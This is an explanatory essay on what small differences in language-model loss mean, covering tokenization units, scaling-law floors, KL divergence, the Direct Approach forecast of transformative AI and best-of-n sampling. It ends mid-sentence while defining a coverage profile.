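# What a small difference in a language model's loss means for what the model can do

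## What does a language model's loss measure?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The loss is the score that this training reduces. Developers know a new model's loss before they test the model on anything else, and the loss falls so regularly with larger models and more text that they plan training runs around it.

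Loss is also hard to interpret. Two successive models may differ by a few hundredths of a unit, and that figure doesn't show whether the newer model only handles commas a little better or has gained an ability a government would want to know about. People who have to judge such a difference usually restate it as something else, such as extra training compute or points on a test. All of these restatements start from the loss, so it helps to define it exactly.

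### Tokens, nats and bytes

A language model does not work in words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. The model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score the model, one takes a piece of real text, looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, and takes the negative logarithm. This is the surprise at that token. A token with probability one costs nothing, a token with probability 1/4 costs ln 4, or about 1.39, and a token with probability 1/1000 costs 6.9. The average over all the tokens of a long text is the cross-entropy loss:

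L = average of −ln q(next token | preceding tokens)

where q is the model's probability. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one nat is about 1.443 bits. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study of how loss falls with scale, uses nats averaged over tokens, and so do the figures below unless another unit stands beside them.

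Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.00 nats is a perplexity of 7.39, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.39 equally likely tokens.

Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Smaller pieces require more predictions, but each one is easier. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares two tokenizers and finds that the new one lowers test perplexity from 324 to 284, about 12 percent, while the loss per character of text falls by only 0.9 percent. Part of the difference arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. At a loss near 5.8 nats, a 0.9 percent fall in loss is a 5 percent fall in perplexity. The rest arises because the new tokenizer splits the text into slightly smaller pieces.

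The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters (one byte for a plain English letter). *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss in nats / ln 2

If a model's loss is 2.00 nats per token on text that averages four bytes per token, dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives 2.89 bits per token, and dividing that by four gives 0.72 bits per byte. By the same conversion, a drop of 0.01 nats per token is a drop of 0.0036 bits per byte.

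Papers disagree about how far this remedy goes. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats bits per byte as directly comparable across tokenizers, because the byte count is a property of the raw text. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) objects that the tokenizer still affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token. These positions seem compatible. Bits per byte fairly compares models together with their tokenizers, but it does not isolate the model. The measure also fails across languages because, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another.

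A language model's loss depends on the text it is measured on as well as on the model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report that their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on computer code and 1.111 on a collection of mathematics problems. Chinchilla's loss is lower than that of Gopher, an older and larger model, by 0.024 bits per byte on web pages and by 0.108 on a set of old books. A reported difference in loss between two models is therefore incomplete unless it names the text.

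### The floor under the loss

No model can bring the loss to zero, because even a reader who knew everything about how people write could not fully predict text. Suppose that after the words "she asked for a cup of", real text continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. A perfect model would give each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, whichever word came next. The average loss of a perfect model over all text is the entropy of the text.

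Now suppose that model A gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2. Its surprise is 0.223 nats when "tea" comes and 1.609 when "coffee" comes, an average of 0.916. The excess over the entropy, 0.223 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the text to the model. In general:

loss of the model = entropy of the text + KL(text‖model)

QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* describes KL divergence as the excess surprise from expecting one distribution when the data come from another. To compute it, one draws samples from the data's distribution, divides each sample's probability under that distribution by its probability under the expected distribution, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the distributions can change the result. In the tea example,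 KL(text‖A) is 0.223, while KL(A‖text) is 0.193.

If somebody knew the entropy of text, the KL term would follow by subtraction, and it would be the exact distance a model still had to go. Nobody does. A language's predictability keeps improving as one takes more of the preceding text into account, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of the entropy converge extremely slowly. Researchers therefore come at the floor from the other side, by watching how loss levels off as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

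L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving only E. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law, and the part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss.

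Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". That would be true of an ideal fit, but existing fits are not reliable enough to be read that way. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, against 1.69 in the original, where the optimisation had stopped too early. The same body of text has only one entropy, so the two estimates cannot both be right. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the fits give similar total losses of 1.92 in the original (before rounding) and 1.97 in the correction. But the reducible loss, which is the part above E, is 0.23 in the original and 0.16 in the correction, almost a third less.

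Later work found that estimates of the floor, E, are uncertain even without a software error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to several independent samples of small models. The curves agreed well near the data, but the estimates of E varied "wildly". Better optimisation does not fix this because, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) explain in *Ambiguous Fits*, quite different combinations of the five constants can fit the same runs almost equally well and give different predictions only at scales where nobody has trained a model yet. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) used web text from August 2026 and could only narrow the floor to between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. At four bytes per token, that range is about 0.3 nats per token wide, which is many times the difference in loss between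 one model and its successor.

E is the level at which the loss curve appears to flatten for one kind of model, with one tokenizer and one way of training. The curve for a better design might flatten at a lower loss, which is a further reason for caution that no amount of data removes. "Reducible loss" therefore always means reducible according to some fit, and it equals KL(text‖model) only if the fitted floor is the true entropy.

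### A loss gap is not a distance between models

The uncertain floor drops out when one compares two models on the same text. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the entropy:

loss of A − loss of B = KL(text‖A) − KL(text‖B)

An evaluator can measure this gap without knowing anything about E. The gap is commonly mistaken for the KL divergence between A and B, but it does not measure how differently the two models behave.

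The tea example shows how large the mistake can be. If model B gives "tea" 0.2 and "coffee" 0.8, the reverse of model A, the two models are equally wrong in opposite directions. B's loss is therefore also 0.916 nats, and the gap is zero. But KL(A‖B) is 0.83 nats, more than the entropy of the continuation. The loss gap is the average of ln(B's probability / A's probability) over real text, while KL(B‖A) is the average of the same logarithm over text sampled from B. The two averages agree if B reproduces real text perfectly, but otherwise they need not.

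Real models behave like this too. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of models from the probabilities they gave to 10,000 passages. Some of the pairs came from Pythia, a public family of models that researchers have trained repeatedly with the same design but different random seeds. Between seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the divergence was around 0.1 bits per byte, or roughly 0.28 nats per token at four bytes per token. Between Pythia models of different sizes, it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte, and between random pairs drawn from all model families, the median was 2.2 bits per byte. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimated the entropy of the passages at about 0.71 bits per byte.

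Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied the same disagreement by pooling predictions. After excluding runs whose loss was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median, they pooled the predictions of eight seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The pool had a loss of 0.562 nats per byte, while its members averaged 0.588. If all eight runs had made the same predictions, pooling would not have lowered the loss.

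Models trained from different random seeds can become less alike in their predictions while the loss of each one falls. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked five small sizes of Pythia model through training, with five seeds for each size. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000, when the models begin to use context, the KL divergence between seeds rose sharply while loss kept falling at every size. On rare tokens, the seeds' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start.

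It is less clear how much token-by-token disagreement between models with equal loss matters for ability. Lourie and colleagues assume, citing earlier evidence, that models with equal loss score alike on tasks if their training data are the same. If that is right, much of this disagreement is harmless. But the assumption is an empirical claim about tasks, and it does not follow from the losses being equal.

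### One hundredth of a nat

The running example will be a fall in loss of 0.01 nats per token. In one version, the reducible loss falls from 0.20 to 0.19, and in the other it falls from 0.05 to 0.04, as it might for a much stronger pair of models. The table assumes a floor of 1.80 nats per token in both versions.

| | Reducible loss 0.20 → 0.19 | Reducible loss 0.05 → 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2.00 → 1.99 | 1.85 → 1.84 |
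| Fall in total loss | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fall in perplexity | 1% | 1% |
| Fall in reducible loss | 5% | 20% |
| Probability ratio over 500 tokens | about 148 | about 148 |

The last row needs explanation. The better model gives each token of real text, on (geometric) average, about 1.01 times the probability that the older model gives it. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and over a passage of 500 tokens the advantage comes to 500 × 0.01 = 5 nats. Since e^5 is about 148, the better model gives a typical passage of real text about 148 times the probability that the older model does. The ratio varies between passages, and the older model will still give some of them a higher probability.

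In the weaker pair, the older model gives the whole passage a probability of about e^−1000, and the newer model gives it about e^−995. The newer model's probability is about 148 times higher, and its loss is half a percent lower. Whether that change is large depends on what one wants to know.

A percentage, as in "half a percent lower loss", is the least useful way to describe an improvement. Most of the loss is a floor that no model can go below, so the percentage is nearly the same whether a model has removed a twentieth or a fifth of the loss above that floor. The percentage also depends on the choice of text. On the Chinchilla figures above, an improvement of 0.01 bits per byte would be 3 percent of the loss on code and 0.9 percent on mathematics problems.

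Dividing by the reducible loss separates the two versions, but the result depends on E, the irreducible loss, which is uncertain. The two fits to the Chinchilla data differ by 0.12 nats in their estimates of E. Lowering E by that amount changes the stronger pair's drop in reducible loss from 20 percent (0.05 to 0.04) to 6 percent (0.17 to 0.16).

The measured difference in loss is 0.01 nats per token in both columns. We can try to interpret its size through the amount of text needed to tell a model's output from human writing, the number of extra attempts that would make up for the difference, the extra training compute needed to achieve it, the change in task scores, or how much closer the model gets to some threshold of ability. These interpretations may disagree, so an evaluator who worries that the newer model has become dangerous has to decide which to trust.

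## How much text does it take to tell a model's output from the real thing?

Suppose a judge reads a stream of text one token at a time and has to work out whether it comes from a person or a language model. The better the model imitates people, the more the judge has to read. For a judge who reasons perfectly, the KL divergence roughly determines how much text that is, so it can be used to convert a loss in nats into a length of text. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based a forecast of advanced AI on this conversion in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

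### Evidence per token

An ideal judge knows how probable each token is under human writing and under the model. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by (human probability / model probability). The log odds start at zero if both sources are equally likely, and each token adds the logarithm of that ratio. When a person is writing, the average addition is KL(text‖model), so a divergence of 0.05 nats per token gives the judge an average of 0.05 nats of evidence per token.

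The judge stops when the odds reach a level chosen in advance. For 90 percent confidence that level is 9 to 1 in either direction, so the log odds must reach +2.197 or −2.197. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test, and it goes back at least to Abraham Wald in 1945.

Its expected length takes two steps to derive. A judge who stops at confidence γ is right with probability γ, so the log odds end at ln(γ/(1−γ)) on the correct side with probability γ and equally far out on the wrong side with probability 1−γ. The average end point is (2γ−1) × ln(γ/(1−γ)). By a result of Wald's, the average end point also equals the expected number of tokens times the average evidence per token. Dividing gives:

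expected tokens ≈ (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / KL

At 90 percent confidence, the numerator is 0.8 × 2.197, or 1.76. The table applies the formula to the running example, assuming that the floor of 1.80 nats is right and that the reducible loss equals the KL divergence. The last column is for a judge who needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge.

| KL (nats per token) | Ideal judge | Judge 50 times slower |
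|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.8 tokens | 440 tokens |
| 0.19 | 9.3 tokens | 463 tokens |
| 0.05 | 35 tokens | 1,760 tokens |
| 0.04 | 44 tokens | 2,200 tokens |

With the same 0.01-nat fall in loss, an ideal judge has to read half a token more to tell the model's output from real text in the weaker pair, and nine tokens more in the stronger pair.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) runs the test on real text to find out which of two models predicts it better. The evidence per token is then the difference between the two losses, and the floor cancels. With a difference of 0.01 nats per token, the average log odds reach 9 to 1 after about 220 tokens, the length of a long paragraph, for both the weaker and the stronger pair.

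The formula can mislead because loss gives only KL(text‖model), the rate at which evidence builds up when a person is writing. When the model is writing, the rate is KL(model‖text), which can't be calculated from the loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, treats the two as equal once the model is close to human text. That is often reasonable, but it can fail badly. If a model copies human writing perfectly except that one token in a hundred is gibberish no person would produce, its KL(text‖model) is 0.01 nats, for which the formula gives 175 tokens. A judge reading the model's output would decide after about 89 tokens on average, usually because some gibberish had appeared. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* raises the same worry about rare but obvious tells, such as the misshapen hands in some AI-generated pictures.

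### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu worked at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their method, the Direct Approach, is meant to bound the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Barnett and Besiroglu's central quantity is k-performance, the average number of samples of a model's work that a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert's. They illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a program, and nearly all games end sooner, then the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster. For language, the samples are tokens, and the intended task is writing scientific papers.

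Human judges are not ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a "slowdown factor". A judge with a slowdown of 50 takes in a fiftieth of the evidence and needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. They also say the factor can describe a judge who notices only one piece of evidence in 50 but weighs it correctly, and the expected length of text is the same.

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, so Barnett and Besiroglu polled colleagues. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of the forecast, uses a median of 53, with 15 percent of the probability below about 10 and 15 percent above 290. Liu later tried to estimate the factor from *Human or Not?*, an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine. Players saw perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and guessed correctly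 60 to 70 percent of the time, which implies that they gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that an ideal judge would gain 0.14 nats per token against a model with GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the game mixed several models whose developers had not published their losses, and because casual players are not the trained experts that Barnett and Besiroglu have in mind.

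The required length of text is also a guess. Epoch AI started from the length of the average scientific paper, 8.4 pages or about 5,600 tokens, and estimated an 80 percent chance that the required length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens.

Barnett and Besiroglu relate text length to compute by treating the reducible loss in the Hoffmann scaling law as the KL divergence. For a given number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic), the law gives the split between model size and data that minimizes the reducible loss. In Liu's version, this minimum is 1070 / C^0.154 nats per token, where C is the number of FLOP. The length of text over which a model passes is inversely proportional to that loss, so a hundred times the compute only doubles the length.

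Suppose the target is one 5,600-token paper, with a slowdown of 50 and 90 percent confidence. The KL divergence must be 50 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.016 nats per token. With the published constants, this takes roughly 3 × 10^31 FLOP, compared with 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. If the slowdown is 10 rather than 50, the required compute rises more than 30,000-fold. An error in the slowdown factor changes the compute estimate this much because the exponent, 0.154, is so small.

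Two analyses built on the same equation gave answers ranging from a few years to practically never. Epoch AI combined the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware prices and better algorithms, and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57 percent chance that it comes by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2084. Liu assumed a slowdown of 10 and made no allowance for cheaper hardware or better algorithms. He found that a model whose output could pass for the real thing over the length of a paper would need two billion times GPT-4's compute, at a cost of about 200 years of world output, and concluded that the first human-level system would not be a scaled-up GPT.

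### Does passing for an expert imply an expert's ability?

The forecast assumes that a model is competent if its output can't be told apart from human work. With an ideal judge, this is close to a logical truth, because any defect that human work lacks would help the judge identify the model. For example, if the model's programs failed to run more often than human programs do, the judge could use those failures as evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore let their judge be arbitrarily strong, with tools and unlimited time.

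The slowdown factor undercuts this argument. Over 2,200 tokens at a KL of 0.04, an ideal judge collects 88 nats of evidence, or odds of about 10^38 to 1, while a judge who is 50 times slower has only just become 90 percent sure. The two distributions are still very different, and the premise holds only if the differences the slow judge misses have nothing to do with competence. Many surely are unrelated to it, such as small habits of punctuation or word choice. But a wrong sign in a derivation also changes only a single token, and a reader who cannot repeat an experiment will not notice invented measurements. A large slowdown makes the target easier to reach but also makes reaching it weaker evidence of ability, and the Direct Approach counts only the first effect.

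The *Review* also points out that if the factor only meant judges were too slow, they could notice this and update faster. It suggests that people also take some evidence to favour the wrong side. The first objection doesn't apply to Barnett and Besiroglu's second reading, in which the judge misses most of the evidence, because nobody can correct for clues they never saw. Neither reading accounts for gibberish, which a person would spot as fast as an ideal judge. The slowdown probably varies a great deal with the kind of mistake a model makes. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that would partly test this, in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent confident, with rewards for speed and calibration.

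A model can match people's abilities without imitating them closely, as Barnett and Besiroglu say themselves. A program can play Go very well in a style that no human player would mistake for a human's. A model that wrote flawless proofs in an odd notation could do a mathematician's work, even though it would fail the imitation test at once. The compute figure is therefore an upper bound: imitating people closely enough is one way to get their abilities, and other ways may take less compute. Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" because it holds only for given values of the uncertain inputs. To turn it into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the requirements towards 10^25 FLOP, multiplying the distance in powers of ten by 5/7, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. Epoch AI based this correction on a judgement about how loose the bound is, not on a measurement.

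Even if a judge can recognise a model's output within 40 tokens, that does not imply an upper limit on what the model can do. For an evaluator, this matters more than the forecast.

### Weak points in the extrapolation

Converting to text length requires the KL divergence, which depends on the uncertain floor. Lowering the floor by 0.12 nats, the gap between the two Chinchilla fits, cuts the number of tokens the ideal judge must read for the stronger pair from 35 and 44 to 10 and 11, and the improvement then adds less than one token. Outside estimates of the entropy don't settle how high the floor is. Liu converts the original Chinchilla floor to 0.54 bits per character, while estimates from text compression and guessing games cluster around 0.8, but most of those are upper limits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that entropy keeps falling as context grows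 to at least 10,000 characters in many kinds of text, so a floor fitted to models that use less context would be too high.

A defender can answer that the floor is only a shortcut, because one could instead measure how much text judges need for models of several sizes and extrapolate. The slowdown factor doesn't require the entropy of human writing either. Liu suggests measuring it by asking people to tell two language models apart, since both models' probabilities are known exactly.

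The length of the extrapolation is harder to defend, because the 3 × 10^31 FLOP in the example above is about 50 million times Chinchilla's compute. Scaling laws can predict some way ahead. The open research project Marin used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model, and registered the forecast before training the model with 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the final loss came within 0.2 percent of the forecast. This is a success, but 0.2 percent of a loss near 2 nats is 0.004 nats, already a quarter of the KL divergence allowed for the 5,600-token paper. Mlodozeniec and Frei also found equally good fits for four sets of training runs, including Delphi's, that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed for a given loss when extrapolated to 300 times the largest run. One accurate forecast over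 a factor of 300 therefore gives little assurance about an extrapolation over a factor of 50 million.

Barnett and Besiroglu also assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate. Tokens depend on one another, so they treat text as stationary (its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading) and ergodic (one long enough sample represents the whole). Under those conditions, a theorem guarantees that the average surprise over a long text settles at the cross-entropy. They concede that natural language meets neither condition. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) describes long-range dependencies between distant parts of a document, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports that models learn such structure only gradually during training. A model could therefore match human text within a paragraph but diverge from it over a chapter, which would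 make its output detectable sooner than its average loss suggests.

The KL divergence of a whole passage is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over the preceding text, whether or not the text is stationary. One can therefore measure the loss separately at each distance into a document and add up the results. If the text is not stationary, one can't assume that a single rate applies at every position.

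The last objection is that a low loss on web text shows that a model predicts web writers, most of whom are not scientists. The average loss could fall because the model had learned more about recipes and football. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models to see how gaps between different kinds of text change with scale, because a single test set averages over them. Barnett and Besiroglu can reply that their method works for any task whose output is a sequence of tokens, so one should measure the divergence on expert papers. That seems right in principle, since a near-perfect predictor of such papers would have to continue an expert's argument as the expert would, though even perfect imitation would only match the experts. But the scaling law would then need constants fitted to expert papers, and Epoch AI used the ones for internet text, widening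 its guesses to allow for the mismatch.

### What the corrected fit did to the forecast

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data, revising the main empirical input to Besiroglu's own forecast. The original optimisation had stopped early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over training runs instead of summing them. They had also rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Their formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had used 20. The refit gives about 20. Its data exponent is 0.37, so loss falls faster with scale, and a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the length of text that can pass as real by 2.3 instead of 2. The compute required for the 5,600-token paper drops from 3 × 10^31 FLOP to about 2 × 10^29.

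Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, put the new constants into Epoch's published code in May 2024. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10 to 19 percent. Including five outlying training runs that the refit had dropped brought the median forward again, to 2040. The code and the online model make different assumptions, which is why these dates are so much later than 2029. (Convergence Analysis itself read a median of 2033 from the online model.)

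Changing the guesses about judges moves the date at least as much. The online model's median is 2033. Convergence Analysis found that the median moved to 2076 when judges were assumed to be only two to five times slower than ideal, and to 2057 when ten times as much convincing text was required. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* ran the model with tournament forecasters' views on spending and algorithms. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, which the forecasters themselves gave less than a 20 percent chance.

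At the end of 2026, the forecast could still be right. Epoch AI put a 10 percent chance on transformative AI by 2025, and its median is still three years off. We learn more by applying the equation to individual models. With a slowdown of 10 and odds of 10 to 1, Liu calculated that GPT-4 should pass for human over about 170 tokens. By the same formula, a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would manage about 350, which is less than a page. Current models write working programs many times longer than that. This is consistent with an upper bound, but it means that models became useful long before the imitation test would have shown it.

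## How many extra attempts is a KL difference worth?

A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by answering the same question many times and submitting only its best answer. If we knew how many attempts that took, we could express the difference between the two models as a number of attempts. That number is easy to picture and can be converted into a cost in money. It also matters for misuse, because someone who needs one working piece of malicious code may not care how many earlier versions failed.

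A well-known formula relates the number of attempts to KL divergence in nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that, by this formula, shifting a model's answers by 10 nats takes around 60,000 attempts. The formula is too narrow to convert a loss difference into an equivalent number of attempts.

### From attempts to nats

The formula applies to best-of-n sampling. The model writes n independent answers to a prompt, a scorer (an automatic test, a person or another model) rates them, and only the highest-rated answer is returned. This produces good answers more often than a single try would. The KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the model's ordinary distribution measures how far the selection has shifted it.

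To derive that divergence, suppose that no two answers ever get the same score. Give each answer a rank u, the share of the model's answers that score lower. The rank of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its rank has density n × u^(n−1), where a single answer has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers:

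KL(best-of-n‖model) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n answers, the average of ln u is −1/n. Therefore:

KL(best-of-n‖model) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Attempts (n) | KL (nats per answer) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column gives the chance that the selected answer beats one fresh answer from the same model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The bound follows because each of n + 1 random answers is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n chooses from n of them.

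When n is large, the second term of the formula is almost exactly 1, so n ≈ e^(KL + 1). Each additional nat multiplies the number of attempts by about 2.7, and a KL of 10 nats corresponds to e^11, or roughly 60,000 attempts. After the first 64, the win rate can rise by only 1.5 percentage points. The remaining attempts matter when only a very rare answer is useful.

### The formula gives a minimum

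Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, which doubles its probability. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with the number of attempts, n.

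The formula is nearly right as long as n times the probability of the selected answer is much smaller than 1, so that the model rarely produces the same answer twice. When that product is large, the error has no limit. Beirami and colleagues found that for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at about 20 attempts. They also constructed a model with five outputs, where the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. Selection soon settles on the best of the four common outputs, and the divergence stays at about 1.4 nats until n approaches 10,000 and the rare output starts to appear. The divergence then climbs towards 9.2 nats.

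Since the true divergence is never above the formula, the number of attempts that one gets by inverting the formula is a minimum. It can be well below the real number. Suppose an older model solves a certain problem in 1 percent of its attempts and a newer one in 50 percent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts goes by the name pass@k, and for a single problem *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives it as:

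pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

The older model needs 69 attempts to reach 50 percent. If we look only at whether an answer is right or wrong, the KL divergence of the newer model from the older is 1.61 nats, and inverting the formula gives only 13 attempts. The derivation assumed that no two answers tie, but on a pass/fail test almost all of them do.

Even with a perfect scorer, the number of attempts and the gain in quality that correspond to one nat also depend on how the answer is selected. One alternative to fixing n is to keep drawing answers until one clears a threshold. If a quarter of the model's answers clear it, this takes four attempts on average, shifts the distribution by 1.39 nats and wins 87.5 percent of the time. Best-of-four shifts it by only 0.64 nats and wins at most 80 percent of the time. A best-of-n procedure with the same 1.39-nat shift could win about 91 percent of the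 time, but it would need roughly ten attempts.

### Somebody has to recognise the good answer

A correct answer among many attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Researchers often report pass@k as a measure of what a model can do, but *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) cautions that this measure does not require the model to identify its own correct answers. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and someone may be able to make full use of 60,000 attempts at one. But if the task is to write a laboratory procedure that takes a week to try out, a person can use very few attempts.

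With an unreliable scorer, extra attempts can do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they let one large scorer, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for the truth. They trained smaller scorers on its preferences, chose the best of n answers by a small scorer's rating, and then looked up how the large scorer rated the choice. The true rating rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain followed this curve:

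gain = d × (α − β × d)

α and β depend on the quality of the small scorer. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best result came at 2 nats, or about 19 attempts, then at 8 nats, or about 8,000 attempts, selection would do no better than keeping the first answer, because that many attempts are likely to include a bad answer that the scorer greatly overrates. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave very little improvement, however many attempts were made. Gao and colleagues also found that, with the same scorer, a larger model gained less from selection than a smaller one.

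One remedy is to select less greedily. In soft best-of-n, the procedure draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). (This β is a setting of the procedure, unrelated to the one in the curve.) At β = 0 the scores have no influence, and as β grows the procedure approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse how this behaves when the scorer makes mistakes. If scores run from 0 to R, the KL divergence is at most:

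ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−βR)) )

With 64 attempts and βR = 2, that is 1.9 nats. However large n is, it can't exceed βR, which is 2 nats here, so more attempts barely raise it. Beyond a certain point, extra attempts therefore stop shifting the distribution, and they also stop yielding answers that the scorer overrates by more and more. The guarantee for the soft version depends on a weighted average of the scorer's errors, rather than on its largest error on any answer, as the guarantee for ordinary best-of-n does. However, the soft version sometimes passes over the best answer even when the scorer is right.

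In a small test in the 2025 workshop version of the same paper, a model with about a billion parameters answered prompts from a safety dataset, a strong or a weak scorer selected among the answers, and another language model judged the results. With the weak scorer, quality fell at large n, and softening the selection reduced the fall. Theorists still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reopens the question of whether best-of-n is inferior to other methods when its scorer is learned.

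### Why a loss gap does not convert

The KL divergence in the best-of-n formula compares two policies, where a policy is a procedure that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. One policy is the model, and the other is the same model with selection. They differ only because selection favours answers that score higher. Two separately trained models also differ in many other ways, such as phrasing, layout and choice of examples, which add to the divergence without making the answers better.

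Converting KL divergence into extra attempts can give badly wrong results. Kishino and colleagues found a divergence of 0.28 nats per token between Pythia models trained with different random seeds. For two such models, the divergence over a 500-token answer would be 140 nats, and the formula would give around 10^61 attempts, even though neither model is noticeably better than the other. Gao and colleagues similarly note that some changes during training raise a model's KL divergence without affecting its score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its scores, increases KL divergence far more than best-of-n does for the same improvement.

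We can infer even less about extra attempts from a loss gap, because it is not a KL divergence between the two models. Inverting the formula for the running example's 5 nats over 500 tokens gives about 400 attempts, but that figure has no clear meaning. We can't tell from the loss whether the older model would need two attempts or two million to match the newer one on a given problem.

### The coverage profile

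Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, connect loss and attempts more carefully. They start from a reference, such as the distribution of answers in the training data, and ask how much of it the model could reach in a given number of tries. For each reference answer, one divides the probability that the reference gives it by the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is the share of reference answers for which this ratio is at least N:

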